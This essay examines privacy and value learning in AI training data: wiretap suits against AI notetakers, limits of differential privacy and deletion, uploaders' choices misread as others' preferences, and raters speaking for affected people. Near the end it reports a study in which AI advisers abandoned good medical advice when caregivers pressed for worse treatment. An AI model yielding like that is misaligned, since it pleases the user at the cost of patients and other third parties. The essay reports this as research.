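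According to its privacy policy at the time, Otter trained its AI on de-identified recordings and on transcripts that might contain personal information. Otter asked account holders to make sure they had the necessary permissions from "co-workers, friends or other third parties". Like the clause in the home-security company ADT's policy, this makes customers responsible for getting consent from people the company never contacts.

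MoFo's *Wiretapping Theories Reach AI Notetakers* explains that US federal wiretap law generally requires the consent of only one party to a conversation, so the Otter account holder's consent may be enough. California requires everyone's consent to record a confidential conversation. The plaintiffs also rely on an exception in the federal law, under which one party's consent does not count if the purpose of the interception was a crime or a civil wrong. They argue that Otter had such a purpose because it took people's conversations to train its systems for profit.

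The case is now part of a combined class action, *In re Otter.AI Privacy Litigation*. According to MLex's *US judge allows core privacy claims against Otter.ai to proceed* (2026), Judge Eumi Lee refused in August 2026 to dismiss its main claims, which fall under the federal and Californian wiretap laws and Illinois's biometric privacy law. She dismissed the computer-hacking claims and several narrower privacy claims but allowed the plaintiffs to revise them.

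Otter had argued that it only provided a service for its customers. Whether that defence works depends largely on whether Otter also used the conversations for training. Baird Holm's *Core Privacy Claims Against AI Note Taking Platform Survive Dismissal* (2026) explains that the complaint plausibly alleged that Otter used conversations for its own commercial purposes, including developing machine-learning models. The plaintiffs can therefore argue that Otter was a third-party eavesdropper under Californian law. At this stage the judge decided only that they may try to prove it, although Clifford Chance presents the decision as a finding that Otter was one. If the plaintiffs succeed, a company that trains on meetings could need every participant's consent in cases where a simple recording tool would not.

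The ruling also shows that people who want to keep a conversation private may have to describe part of it in a court filing. Clifford Chance reports that plaintiffs who call a conversation confidential have to give details of what it was about, and that words such as "private" or "sensitive" are not enough. According to Mealey's (2026), in *Some Claims Dismissed In Class Action Case Against Otter.ai Over Privacy Concerns*, several plaintiffs had not shown that they could reasonably expect privacy.

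Someone the participants only talked about would have an even harder case, because wiretap claims concern intercepted communications and nobody intercepted anything she said.

Meeting participants may not notice newer recorders. *The Call is Coming from Inside the AI as Wiretap Claims Multiply* (Bleicher and Landis, 2026) describes a lawsuit against Granola, whose program allegedly captures the sound on a user's computer without joining the meeting as a visible participant. According to the complaint, Granola uses anonymised meeting data from some subscription plans to improve its models unless the customer opts out. The other participants can't opt out unless they have accounts.

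Whether a person can turn an AI feature off may matter legally. In July 2026 another judge dismissed a complaint about Google's use of its Gemini AI in Gmail, Chat and Meet, partly because the plaintiffs could turn the features off themselves and so had no standing to ask for an injunction. That reasoning would not fit someone who writes to a Gmail user, since only the user controls the account's settings. The plaintiffs have since amended their complaint.

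### Why a secret has no clear borders

Even if every participant in a conversation could opt out, a secret might remain in the dataset. Brown and colleagues give an invented example. Alice texts Bob that she is getting divorced, and Bob asks who will have custody of the children. Later he tells Charlie about the divorce in a separate conversation. If Alice opts out and a curator deletes everything she wrote, Bob's question and his message to Charlie still reveal the divorce. If the curator deletes her whole conversation with Bob, the message to Charlie remains, in a conversation that Alice never joined.

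Their argument has four steps:

1. A model preserves privacy only if it reveals private information to the right people in the right context.
2. Technical protections work on defined pieces of data, such as a phone number, a document or everything that one user wrote.
3. A secret seldom stays within one such piece, because people express it in different words and others repeat it.
4. So a method can fully protect each piece of data and still fail the person whom the secret concerns.

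Brown and colleagues argue that information can remain secret even when many people discuss it. Their example is the Panama Papers, leaked files about offshore companies that more than 300 journalists discussed for over a year before publication. Removing duplicate texts from their emails would not have protected the investigation, because the journalists discussed the same subject in different words.

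The third step has held up well, although Brown and colleagues wrote when software was much worse at understanding text. They gave "Did you hear she's getting a divorce?" as an example of a message that is hard to connect with Alice. Given the earlier messages, a current language model could probably make the connection. But some of the context may not be in the text. Bob's message, for example, doesn't show whether Alice had asked him to keep quiet.

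People who are told a secret remember it but use discretion about when to mention it, and a model could in principle do the same. *IDP-Bench* (2026) tests how well language models understand privacy that depends on other people. It also cites a 2024 finding that a model's answers to questions about privacy do not reliably predict its behaviour when it carries out a user's instructions. A developer who relies on a model's discretion would therefore have to test its behaviour as well as its answers.

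Brown and colleagues also conclude that individual users cannot properly consent to training on sensitive conversations. They argue that everyone who holds the information would have to agree, because the whole group is responsible for sharing or hiding it. This explains why Bob's agreement is not enough, but it gives the group too much authority. Charlie knows about the divorce only from gossip, and it would be odd if he had as much say over it as Alice.

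Brown and colleagues recommend training models only on text that its authors explicitly intended for the public, and adapting them to private data only on the user's own device. This would keep Bob's messages out of a general model. It would work less well for the exported group chat in which six friends discussed a colleague's illness, because the member who posted it on a forum intended the public to read it. They also warn that people sometimes publish text to violate someone else's privacy. The recommendation protects the colleague only if her intention counts too, and a curator can't learn her intention from a post she didn't write.

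### What differential privacy promises

*Differential privacy* limits how much any one piece of data can affect the model, whatever the data contains, so the developer doesn't have to find the secrets.

The formal definition compares two *neighbouring* datasets, *D* and *D′*, which are identical except for one unit of data. Let *M* be a training method that involves some randomness, so that it can produce different models from the same data. *M* is differentially private if, for every pair of neighbours and every set *S* of possible models,

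P[*M*(*D*) ∈ *S*] ≤ e^ε · P[*M*(*D′*) ∈ *S*] + δ.

ε limits how far the probabilities can differ, and δ, which is normally tiny, allows some extra difference. If both are 0, the unit has no effect on the result. If ε is 1, the unit can make any outcome at most about 2.7 times as likely, apart from the extra difference δ allows.

Developers usually achieve this by changing how the model learns. For each batch of data, the software calculates how each unit would change the model, shrinks any change that exceeds a fixed limit, and adds random noise to the combined result. A lower ε requires more noise, which tends to make the model less accurate.

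Unlike software that searches for names, this method can protect a secret without detecting it. But the guarantee covers one *privacy unit* at a time, and the developer chooses the unit.

*Record-level* protection treats one item of training data, such as a sentence, a document or a chat, as the unit to protect. Brown and colleagues note that small units are convenient because developers often split text this way for training. *Account-level* protection treats everything from one account as the unit, so it covers a user who mentions the same secret in several chats. Accounts don't always match people, since someone may have several accounts and a family may share one.

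*Person-level* protection can mean protecting either everything a person wrote, across all their accounts, or everything in the dataset about that person. Only the second would cover mentions of Alice's divorce in Bob's messages.

### Eight mentions from five accounts

The choice of unit can greatly change how strong the promise is. Suppose a company trains a model on forum posts and conversations with its chatbot, and the colleague's illness appears in eight records from five accounts, none of which is hers.

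| Account | Records that reveal the illness | How they refer to her |
|---|---|---|
| The member who exported the group chat | The post with the chat, and a later reply | Full name in the post, "she" in the reply |
| A reader of the forum | Two replies that quote the chat | Full name |
| Another member of the group chat | Two requests for help with a get-well card | First name |
| Her manager | A request for an email about covering her work | "Our accountant" |
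| Her sister | A question about the treatment | "My sister" |

The exported chat contains the words of six people, but it counts as one record and belongs to the account of the member who posted it. Even the people who wrote the messages would therefore get no separate protection for them.

To compare the model with one trained on data that never mentions the illness, we can remove the mentions one record at a time, which gives nine datasets, each a neighbour of the next. With δ = 0 and ε = 1, each step multiplies the bound by e, so eight steps give e⁸. If the unit is an account, each step can remove everything one account reveals about the illness, so five steps are enough.

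| Privacy unit | Steps needed to remove every mention | Bound on the ratio of probabilities |
|---|---|---|
| One record | 8 | e⁸ ≈ 2,981 |
| One account | 5 | e⁵ ≈ 148 |
| Everything about one person | 1 | e ≈ 2.7 |

Now let *S* be the set of models that name the colleague's illness when someone asks about her. Without any mention in the data, the chance of such a model might be 1 in 10,000, since a model can be right by luck. With all eight mentions included, record-level protection guarantees only that the chance is at most about 30%. Account-level protection limits it to about 1.5%, and protection of everything about her would limit it to about 0.03%. If the chance of being right by luck were 1 in 1,000, the record-level bound would exceed 100% and guarantee nothing.

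These are upper limits. Brown and colleagues point out that models often leak less than the mathematics allows, and eight passing mentions among billions of texts may leave no trace. But the main reason to choose differential privacy over simpler methods is its guarantee, which here weakens exponentially as more people repeat the secret. For the Panama Papers, with 300 accounts and the same settings, the bound would be e³⁰⁰, which is too large to be useful.

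A value of ε therefore means little unless the developer also names the unit. A company could truthfully advertise a model with ε = 1 and still offer the colleague almost no protection.

Protecting everything about one person looks best in the table, but it would be hard to do. To limit the combined effect of the eight records, the software would first need data linking "our accountant", "my sister" and the full name in the forum post to the same woman. It would need the same kind of data for everyone else in the dataset. A list of which texts concern which people would reveal more than most of the texts themselves. The groups of texts would also overlap, because one message can reveal something about several people.

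Brown and colleagues describe a similar ideal, in which the unit is a secret, and raise the same difficulty. The developer would have to know where each secret begins and ends, and differential privacy was attractive because it doesn't require that knowledge.

### Removing names and deleting on request

Developers can also use two simpler methods: removing names and deleting texts on request.

In the colleague's case, software that removed names perfectly would change five of the eight records: the exported chat, the two replies that quote it and the two requests about the card. The other three records contain no name. Removing the names would make it harder for a stranger to learn about her illness by asking a model about her by name, though people who know her could still recognise the story.

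The tool that WildChat's curators used to remove personal details works by fixed rules and often missed details in an unusual format. Brown and colleagues give the example of a social security number with its digits spelled out in words. A more aggressive filter would catch more, but they warn that removing everything that could let a reader infer a secret might leave almost no text.

A deletion request can go further because it can cover a whole record, including the story. The colleague could search for her name, find the exported chat, and ask the forum and the AI company to delete it along with the replies that quote it. The European right to be forgotten supports such requests, and *A Study of Privacy-preserving Language Modeling Approaches* (2025) names it as a legal reason to protect privacy in language models.

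She can't find or delete the four chatbot requests because they are in other people's accounts, though those people can delete them. If she asked the company to search for them, her request would become a ninth record of the illness, and a search for her name would still miss her manager's and her sister's requests.

Deletion works better for people who speak than for people whom others discuss. ZwillGen's *The First Major AI Meeting Assistant Lawsuit* (2026) reports the plaintiffs' allegation that Otter creates voiceprints to recognise speakers across meetings. A company could use such a voiceprint to find and delete everything Brewer had said, but not what other people had said about him. Voiceprints are also the basis of the plaintiffs' claims under Illinois's biometric privacy law.

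When a product depends on other people's consent, the law firm ZwillGen advises the company to get that consent itself or to design the product so that nobody can use it without consent. A meeting recorder could ask everyone on the call. A chatbot company can't ask the people its users mention, because it doesn't know who "my sister" is. If the company left private chats out of its training data altogether, it would exclude all four chatbot requests without having to identify anyone, but the four forum posts would remain.

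## What an upload reveals about the preferences of someone else

A model can misrepresent people without revealing their private information. If a developer treats uploads as evidence of what people want, the model may attribute a wish held only by the uploader to the person in a photo. Value learning is especially prone to this mistake because it infers preferences from behaviour, and the person who uploads a photo is often not the person in it.

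### Behaviour as evidence

The classic method for inferring preferences from behaviour is *inverse reinforcement learning*. In ordinary reinforcement learning, a developer supplies a reward function, which scores outcomes, and the system learns behaviour that scores well. In the inverse version, the system observes someone's behaviour and looks for a reward function that would explain it.

The method assumes that people choose roughly what is best for them. *Learning the Preferences of a Learning Agent* (Abdel Sadek, Bedaywi et al., 2026) relaxes this assumption for people who are still finding out what they like, such as a film viewer who tries several genres before settling on thrillers. If we assume only that her average loss from bad choices shrinks towards zero, a system can learn which option suits her best, but not how much she values the others.

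Jeon, Milli and Dragan (2020), in *Reward-rational (implicit) choice*, extended the approach to many other kinds of behaviour by treating each as a choice from a set of options. In a simplified form of their model, the probability that a person picks option *c* from the set *C* is

P(*c* | *r*, *C*) = exp(β·*r*(*c*)) / Σ exp(β·*r*(*c′*)),

where the sum runs over every option *c′* in *C*. Here *r*(*c*) is the reward of an option to the person choosing, and β measures how reliably she picks the better options. If β is 0 she chooses at random, and if it is very large she almost always takes the best one.

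When someone switches off a robot, for example, she could have let it carry on, so her choice is evidence that carrying on would have been worse. The system then applies Bayes' rule. It multiplies the prior probability of each possible reward function by the probability that a person with that reward function would have made the observed choice, then rescales the results to add up to 1.

The person does not have to be present for a system to infer their preferences. Jeon and colleagues explain that if a carpet beside a paved path is spotless, a robot can infer that people have deliberately kept off it. A photo on a public page is also a trace of past choices. But Jeon and colleagues do not discuss uploads, so applying their formula to the party photo is an extrapolation. All the probabilities in the photo examples are invented.

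Unlike a carpet, which stays clean only if everybody keeps off it, a photo becomes public as soon as one person posts it. Suppose each guest who has the party photo would post it with probability 0.4 if the child's mother were happy with that, and 0.2 if she objected. If only one guest has the photo, finding it online raises the probability that the mother is happy from 0.5 to 0.67. If five guests have it and decide independently, the probability rises only to 0.58, because one of them would probably have posted it even if she objected.

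### The chooser and the options

To use the formula, a developer has to know who made the choice and what else that person could have done. The guest chose to post the party photo, so the reward in the formula is hers. The passer-by made no choice, so his set of options has only one element and the fraction equals 1 whatever he would have preferred. His appearance in the photo is therefore no evidence of his preferences.

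*Choice Set Misspecification in Reward Inference* (Freedman, Shah and Dragan, 2021) examines what happens when a system is wrong about which options a person chose from. In its example, a supermarket stocks two packs of peanuts, but a shopper notices only the expensive one in flashy packaging and buys it. A robot that assumes she compared both packs will infer that she likes flashy packaging and high prices.

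In their simulations, some errors of this kind made no difference on average. The worst results came when the best option on the robot's list was one the person never had, and the list also lacked some options she did have. Her choice could then be the worst option on the robot's list, so the robot inferred the opposite of what she wanted. The average loss was about nine times as large as when the robot's list only contained extra options, although a few extreme cases raised that average.

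A system can make a similar error about someone who knows about a photo and says nothing. It might assume that he could have had the photo removed without any trouble, and take his silence as approval. But he may have had to choose between leaving the photo up and quarrelling with a friend. Suppose the public photo is worth 1 to him if he likes it and −2 if he doesn't, a quarrel is worth −3, and β is 1. Starting from a probability of 0.5 that he likes the photo, a system that ignores the quarrel raises it to 0.86, while one that accounts for the quarrel raises it only to 0.57. The second system is closer to how people behave, since many of the people in the photo survey by Such and colleagues kept quiet to avoid upsetting anyone.

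### The party photo in numbers

Suppose a system is estimating the probability that a person shown in the party photo wants it public, and starts at 0.5. If it mistakes that person for the uploader, it will use the rates at which people post pictures of themselves, which might be 80% for pictures they want public and 10% for those they don't. The probability then rises to 0.5 × 0.8 / (0.5 × 0.8 + 0.5 × 0.1) = 0.89.

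The correct rates depend on how the guest who posted the photo responds to the other person's wishes.

| Assumption | Posting rate if the person wants the photo public | Posting rate if not | Probability after one photo | Odds after ten photos |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The person shown is the uploader | 0.8 | 0.1 | 0.89 | 8¹⁰ to 1, or over a billion to 1 |
| The guest takes some account of the person's wishes | 0.6 | 0.4 | 0.60 | 58 to 1 |
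| The guest ignores the person's wishes | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.50 | 1 to 1 |

If the guest ignores the person's wishes, the guest posts at the same rate whatever the person wants. However high or low that rate is, the system learns nothing about those wishes, even from ten photos, while a system that mistakes the person for the uploader becomes practically certain of them.

To get the odds after ten photos, we multiply the probabilities of the separate choices. Jeon and colleagues do the same for a series of observations, assuming the choices are independent once the reward is known. For the considerate guest, multiplying often overstates the evidence. If she decided once that her friend wouldn't mind and then uploaded a whole album, the ten photos count as a single choice, and the odds stay at 1.5 to 1.

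These differences matter when a system acts on its estimate. Suppose an AI assistant could share another picture of the same person, which would benefit them by 1 unit if they want it public and harm them by 4 units if they don't. Sharing is worthwhile only if the probability that they want it public is above 0.8. At 0.89 the assistant would share the picture, but at 0.60 or 0.50 it should ask first.

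### How much an uploader's choice reflects other people

An uploader can take other people's wishes into account only if she knows what they are and cares about them. In the photo survey, uploaders seldom asked before posting photos that led to a conflict.

*Inferring Hidden Motives* (Stanley, Zhang and Lewis, 2025) measured how much people care about a stranger's interests. Participants repeatedly chose between two ways of allocating payoffs to themselves and another player. The choice model resembles that of Jeon and colleagues, but the reward has separate terms for the chooser's own payoff, the other player's payoff, and the inequality between them. Most people put some weight on the stranger's payoff, but roughly nine times more on their own.

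If the same ratio applied to the party photo, a system could learn very little about the passer-by from it. Suppose the guest would post the photo with probability 0.8 if she thought only of herself, and she gives the passer-by's wishes one ninth of the weight they would have if he were posting it himself. She then posts with probability 0.82 if he wants the photo public and 0.76 if he doesn't, so seeing it posted raises the system's estimate that he wants it public from 0.50 to just 0.52. Even that small increase assumes she knows what he wants, as the players in the experiment knew each other's payoffs, and payoffs in a game are a rough stand-in for privacy.

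Uploaders who do care may still choose badly for others. Agranov, Echenique and Saito (2026), in *I Choose For You*, analysed the choices of 267 people about money for themselves and for someone else, in a design that made generosity costly. Most often, people were more cautious about risk and more impatient when choosing for the other person than for themselves. A significant minority were selfish. The experiment did not compare these choices with what the recipients wanted, but it shows that a system can't assume people decide for others as they would for themselves. *Knowledge and Freedom* (2024), a study of paternalism, similarly found that people who could intervene in someone else's decision followed neither their own preference nor the choice that person would have made with full information.

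*Studying and Modeling the Connection between People's Preferences and Content Sharing* (2014) found that participants reported tailoring their film recommendations to the recipient but still mostly shared films they liked themselves. The researchers' explanation is that people first pick something based on their own taste and the context, then decide whether it suits the recipient. If uploaders treat the people in their photos the same way, a posted photo shows that the uploader liked it and expected no serious trouble, which is much weaker than showing that everyone in it wanted it public.

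### People as others choose to show them

The uploader also chooses which photos of a person the system learns from. Suppose the guest took 12 photos of the child at the party, each with a 20% chance of showing the child smiling, and posted a smiling one if she had one. She had a 93% chance of getting at least one, so a system that learned from such posts would greatly overestimate how much children enjoy parties.

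Wang, Morgenstern and Dickerson (2024), in *Large language models that replace human participants*, found a related distortion in text. They asked four language models to answer questions as members of various demographic groups. In studies with 3,200 participants, they compared the models' answers with what people in those groups wrote about themselves and with what outsiders wrote when imitating them.

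When the models were asked what life is like for a person with impaired vision, their answers were significantly closer to the outsiders' answers in 18 of 24 comparisons. When asked about immigration, one model kept referring to what it could not see at the border, although blindness has little to do with most people's views on immigration. The effect did not appear in more constrained tasks, such as judging whether a message was offensive.

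The models date from 2023, so the figures are weak evidence about current ones. The proposed cause is still relevant because it lies in the training data. Scraped text seldom comes with information about who wrote it, and a passage that names a group may well come from someone outside that group.

Uploads about someone else could mislead value learning, as the case of autism shows. According to research that Wang and colleagues cite, carers and relatives have often advocated medical treatment, while autistic people have preferred accommodation and less stigma. A system that learned from parents' posts about their autistic children would learn what the parents want for them, so it might give the children the wrong help even if the parents are loving and it models them well.

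### Approval, mockery and what behaviour leaves open

A repost does not always show what the reposter likes, either. In *When relevance is not Enough* (2014), a study of online fashion shopping, people mostly shared clothes they would buy for themselves, but were also willing to share or give away a small portion of items they disliked. One person may repost an illustrator's drawing because he admires it, and another to make his friends laugh at it.

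Armstrong and Mindermann (2017), in *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents*, proved that behaviour alone cannot settle such questions. They describe a person by a reward function *R* and a *planner* *p*, which stands for everything that turns wishes into actions, including mistakes and biases. Observers see only the resulting behaviour, *p*(*R*). The argument runs as follows:

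1. Any reward function fits any behaviour if the planner is right. For example, a planner could produce the same behaviour whatever the reward.
2. In particular, the opposite reward function always fits. Define a reversed planner −*p* that treats every reward as its negative, so that −*p*(*R*) = *p*(−*R*). Then −*p*(−*R*) = *p*(*R*), which is exactly the behaviour that the system observed.
3. Preferring the simpler explanation does not help, because reversing both the planner and the reward makes the description hardly any longer.
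4. Observing more behaviour does not help either, since the proof already assumes that the system knows what the person would do in every situation.

Someone may repost a drawing because he admires it or because he despises it, and the repost alone doesn't show which. A caption can help, but one that reads "what a masterpiece" may be sarcastic.

People still usually get the joke. Armstrong and Mindermann infer that people must share assumptions about what others are likely to want and what mistakes they tend to make, and that developers will have to build such *normative assumptions* into their systems. Their theorem therefore means that a system's conclusions about preferences depend partly on assumptions that cannot come from the data, not that preferences are unknowable.

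One of the odd explanations in the proof, a planner that ignores the reward, is quite realistic for uploads. The guest would have posted the party photo whatever the passer-by wanted, so the passer-by's wishes had no effect on it. Armstrong and Mindermann call such explanations degenerate. A developer can reasonably rule them out for people acting on their own behalf, because it is absurd to say that someone pursuing her own wishes ignores them. But ruling them out for a stranger in the background would exclude the correct explanation.

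### Votes on other people's posts

The preferences in a dataset can belong to people who neither wrote the text nor are described in it. The Stanford Human Preferences dataset contains 385,000 comparisons from 18 Reddit forums on subjects such as baking and legal advice. Each comparison consists of a question, two replies and a label showing which reply readers preferred.

The label comes from each reply's score, which is 1 plus its positive votes minus its negative ones. Early replies tend to score higher because more people see them, so the researchers used only pairs in which the later reply had the higher score. The posts date from before 2023, but developers still use the data. *When Weak LLMs Speak with Confidence, Preference Alignment Gets Stronger* (2026), for example, trains models on comparisons from four of the forums.

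In the choice formula, the voters are the choosers, and they can vote a reply up, vote it down or scroll past. The labels are evidence of what the voters liked. They are no evidence of how the people who wrote the replies would like an AI system to treat them, and little evidence about the person who asked, who is at most one voter among many. The researchers also excluded comments by the person who asked, so a report that one of the suggestions had failed could not become part of a comparison.

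Whose preferences the votes reflect matters most when the advice concerns someone's life. For example, a woman asks a forum about her brother's gambling debts. Readers may vote for the reply that tells her to cut him off, because it is satisfying to read and they won't have to live with the consequences. She may want to help him, and the thread doesn't include his wishes. A model trained on many such threads could learn to give advice that pleases onlookers.

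Voters may judge an answer about why bread collapses better than the asker can, since some of them are experienced bakers. The researchers chose forums where people value replies for their helpfulness and where comments have some objective basis. They warn that Reddit's users are disproportionately male and from Western, English-speaking countries. Scores are public and influence later votes, so 500 votes are not 500 independent judgements. One of their models predicted the preferred reply in nearly 73% of test cases, but that figure measures how well it predicts votes, not whether the advice worked.

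### Would more data correct the mistake?

Uploaders' errors about other people's preferences average out over the billions of items developers train on if the errors are independent. For example, if some guests overestimate how much their friends want to be seen and others underestimate it by the same amount, the errors largely cancel over a million photos.

The errors from mistaking one person for another don't cancel out, because they all go in the same direction. Suppose only 30% of the people in a large collection of photos want them public, but uploaders post 60% of the photos regardless. A system that assumes people posted their own photos uses the selfie rates, which are 0.8 for people who want their photos public and 0.1 for people who don't. If *w* is the share of people who want their photos public, the system predicts that a fraction 0.1 + 0.7*w* of the photos will appear online.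 Since the actual fraction is 0.6, it estimates that *w* is about 71%.

| Photos | Estimated share who want their photos public | Margin of error (95%) | True share |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | about 71% | ±14 points | 30% |
| 10,000 | about 71% | ±1.4 points | 30% |
| 1,000,000 | about 71% | ±0.14 points | 30% |

More data makes the system more confident in the same wrong answer. The example also gives the system an advantage by letting it count photos that people took but never posted, since a dataset collected from the web contains only posted photos.

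A similar problem arises when people share streaming accounts. In *How does the User's Knowledge of the Recommender Influence their Behavior?* (2021), one person who shared a Netflix account with a relative complained of irrelevant recommendations because the service had mixed their preferences together. Watching more films would not have separated the two sets of preferences.

Theoretical results are mixed on how much a wrong model of the chooser matters when inferring rewards. *Quantifying the Sensitivity of Inverse Reinforcement Learning to Misspecification* (Skalse and Abate, 2024) found that very mild errors in the model can cause very large errors in the inferred reward. *On the Sensitivity of Reward Inference to Misspecified Human Models* (Hong and Bhatia, 2022) also constructed small biases with arbitrarily large effects, but proved that under reasonable assumptions the error in the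 reward grows at most in proportion to the error in the model. In simulations for *Human irrationality* (2021), using the wrong model of a person did far more damage than the person's irrationality.

All three papers consider an imperfect model of the right person. Treating the passer-by as the uploader is a much larger error, since in the correct model his wishes have no connection to the photo. A developer who ignores the difference can therefore take little reassurance from Hong and Bhatia's result, though it is a good reason to believe that better models of uploaders would lead to better inferences.

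A stronger version of the averaging argument relies on what people write about their own experiences, including complaints about strangers' cameras. A large dataset also contains this writing, and a model could learn from it fairly well how people in the passer-by's position tend to feel. But the evidence comes from their complaints, not from the uploaded photos, and people who complain online may not be typical of those who end up in the background.

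### Keeping the people apart

The most basic remedy is for a dataset to record, without naming anybody, whether the uploader is the person shown and whether the uploader asked permission from anyone else shown. The site could ask for this at upload, although some uploaders would answer carelessly or lie. For photos already online, the answer will usually be "unknown".

A system can still use "unknown" sensibly by allowing for both possibilities. If there is a 30% chance that the party photo is a selfie, with the posting rates of 0.8 and 0.1, and a 70% chance that the uploader ignored the person shown and posted half of all photos, one upload raises the probability from 0.50 to 0.61. It would rise to 0.89 if the photo were certainly a selfie. Because the system stays less certain, it will more often have to ask before acting or do nothing.

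The next step is to model the uploader separately, with one term for what she wants and another for what she thinks the person shown wants. Estimating both from her behaviour alone is hard. *Multiagent Inverse Reinforcement Learning via Theory of Mind Reasoning* (2023) simulated teammates in a search-and-rescue task, and its method had difficulty distinguishing whether one of them cared more about the task or about the team. Stanley and colleagues had the advantage of setting the payoffs themselves, and they also asked participants to predict other people's choices. A photo service could borrow the second idea by asking the uploader whether she likes the photo and whether she thinks the others would want it public.

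Asking people about their preferences is better than inferring them from someone else's upload. Jeon and colleagues suggest that a system choose its next question by how much information it expects to gain, and Freedman and colleagues suggest checking with the person which options they actually had. Information is measured in bits, and one bit is enough to decide between two equally likely answers. An honest answer from the person in the photo provides one bit. Observing whether the considerate guest in the example posts the photo provides about 0.03 bits, and observing the guest who ignores everyone else provides none.

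Nobody can ask the passer-by, but researchers could ask a sample of people how they feel about appearing in the background of strangers' photos. They could then replace the arbitrary starting probability of 0.5 with the measured share. This would improve guesses about people like him, but it would not reveal his own view or give anyone permission to use his picture.

No published experiment appears to have directly tested whether systems that learn from uploads confuse the uploader's preferences with those of the people shown. The nearest evidence comes from *GroupMemBench* (Yang, Lai and colleagues, 2026), which tested whether AI memory systems could track who had said or wanted what in a simulated workplace chat. The best system answered 46.0% of the questions correctly, and a simple keyword search did almost as well, at 43.2%.

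Yang and colleagues attribute part of the problem to systems that overwrite one person's statement when someone else contradicts it, instead of keeping both. The scores are low partly because the benchmark includes only questions that a baseline system had failed to answer. The benchmark also tests memory for what people said, which should be easier than inferring the wishes of someone who said nothing.

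A language model can misread even people who do speak. *Can large language models interpret unstructured chat data* (2026) compared a model's reading of group chats about where to eat with human annotations. The model overestimated how assertively members made suggestions and how positively they responded to others' ideas, which made them seem more cooperative than they were. A model with the same tendency might infer that someone who dreads a group holiday is looking forward to it, especially if her only message was "sure, sounds fun".

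For a direct experiment, researchers would need to ask each photo's uploader and the people shown in it, separately, what they wanted. They could then train one system on the uploads alone and another on the same uploads with a record of who was the uploader and who was shown, and test how well each predicted the answers of the people shown.

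## Raters who judge on behalf of the people affected

Developers can pay raters to say which of two answers they prefer, instead of guessing from uploads what people want. But the raters are rarely the people the answers concern. When a woman asks a chatbot what to do about her brother's gambling debts, the reply depends partly on the choices of raters who have never met her or her brother.

### From comparisons to a reward model

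A *reward model* is software that scores answers in order to predict which ones raters will prefer. Developers adjust the scores until they fit the raters' choices as well as possible. The usual formula is the Bradley-Terry model, which Dumoulin, Johnson and colleagues (2023) examine in *A density estimation perspective on learning from pairwise human preferences*:

P(A preferred to B) = e^r(A) / (e^r(A) + e^r(B)),

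where r(A) and r(B) are the scores of the two answers. This is the formula for inferring rewards from choices, with only two options and β set to 1.

Suppose reply A tells the woman to cut her brother off, reply B suggests a repayment plan, and reply C tells her to pay the debts herself. If 75 of 100 raters prefer A to B, the formula puts A's score ln 3 ≈ 1.10 above B's. If two thirds of raters prefer B to C, B's score is ln 2 ≈ 0.69 above C's. A's score is then 1.79 above C's, so the model predicts that 86% of raters would choose A over C, although nobody compared those two.

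The developer then trains the chatbot to give high-scoring answers, usually with a penalty for straying too far from the original model. The brother's wishes affect these numbers only through what raters imagine he wants.

### Rater, user and affected person

The rater compares answers during training, and the user asks a question later. The brother is neither, but he may lose his sister's help because of the answer. Some theories of alignment do not treat someone in his position as a separate party. *AI Alignment and Fiduciary Obligation* (2026) describes a scheme by Gabriel and Keeling with four parties: the AI system, the user, the developer and society. The scheme includes the brother only as a member of society, and it does not list the rater as a separate party.

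Mishra, Beniwal and colleagues (2026), in *When Pleasing the User Compromises Care*, tested how chatbots behave when their advice affects someone other than the user. They used a language model to write 450 cases from clinical guidelines about older people, children and animals. An AI adviser playing a doctor or vet then talked to a simulated caregiver for up to five turns. When the caregiver kept asking for a worse treatment, advice that was good at first turned bad 10 to 51 percentage points more often than in neutral conversations, depending on the model.

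In 112 of the cases about older people, either the patient or the patient's adult child asked for the same worse treatment. The request raised the share of advice that turned bad by 35.4 percentage points when it came from the patient and 33.4 when it came from the child, a difference well within the margin of error. The advisers seldom tried to find out what the patient wanted. When a caregiver asked for worse treatment, they raised the question in only 12.6% of the bad answers and 17.5% of the good final answers.

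This is worrying because the two requests don't have the same standing. An adult can refuse a treatment for himself, but his daughter's dislike of it doesn't count as his refusal.

The size of the effect is uncertain. Another language model judged the advice, and on a matched subset its judgments showed an increase of 46.7 points, while those of two medical trainees showed increases of 20.0 and 16.7. The experiment also doesn't show why the advisers gave in, so training on raters' choices is only one possible cause.

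*Behavioural feasible set* (2026) provides more limited evidence, but it concerns training more directly. It compared a Llama model before and after alignment training by having it rank five groups with a stake in a decision, including shareholders, customers and employees. The training changed which groups the model favoured, but its rankings stayed about as far from an equal balance as before.

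### Predicting the ratings of the people targeted

Researchers have studied this problem most closely for offensive speech, where the text often shows who is affected. Suppose five people rate a comment about a minority on a scale from 0 (harmless) to 4 (very offensive). The only rater from that minority gives it a 4 and the others give it a 0. The average is 0.8, and the comment would count as harmless under a majority vote.

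Fleisig, Abebe and Klein (2023), in *When the Majority is Wrong*, built a system that predicts the ratings of the targeted group instead. They used about 107,600 online comments, each rated by five people who had also answered questions about their background and their experiences online. The system works as follows:

1. One language model reads the comment and names the group or groups it might harm.
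2. The software finds the raters who belong to any of these groups.
3. A second model predicts each of those raters' scores from the comment, their background and their survey answers.
4. The developer compares the predictions with the majority's view and can send disputed comments to a human moderator.

The system's predictions of the targeted group's average rating were off by 0.59 points, compared with 0.76 for a model given no information about the raters. Both errors were larger, at 0.80 and 0.96, for comments that the group found at least somewhat offensive, where a mistake would do the most harm.

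The first step, naming the affected groups, is also unreliable. Fleisig and colleagues checked 100 comments by hand and found that the system had named exactly the right groups for 58% and at least some of the right ones for 81%. Better predictions of a group's opinions don't help if the system has named the wrong group.

A version of the system given only each rater's race, social media use and opinion on whether toxic posts are a problem did about as well as one given full demographic details. Fleisig and colleagues still warn against replacing people with predictions. They suggest using the system to find comments on which a developer should consult more members of the group.

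### Asking raters to guess

Developers could also ask their existing raters to imagine how other people would answer. For *Vicarious Offense and Noise Audit of Offensive Speech Classifiers*, Weerasooriya, Zampieri and colleagues (2023) collected 2,310 YouTube comments on American news videos. They asked Democrats, Republicans and independents whether each comment offended them and whether it would offend people in the other two groups. About 20 people rated each comment, including at least six from each group. The researchers set this minimum because 66% of the raters in a pilot study were Democrats.

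The guesses were poor, and Republicans guessed worst. For example, Republicans expected a comment demanding prison for Donald Trump to offend independents, but it did not.

Pandita, Weerasooriya and colleagues analysed the same ratings further in *Rater Cohesion and Quality from a Vicarious Perspective* (2024). Republicans agreed with one another more about what would offend other groups than about what offended them personally. A shared stereotype would produce this pattern, so agreement among raters is not good evidence that they understand the people they are speaking for.

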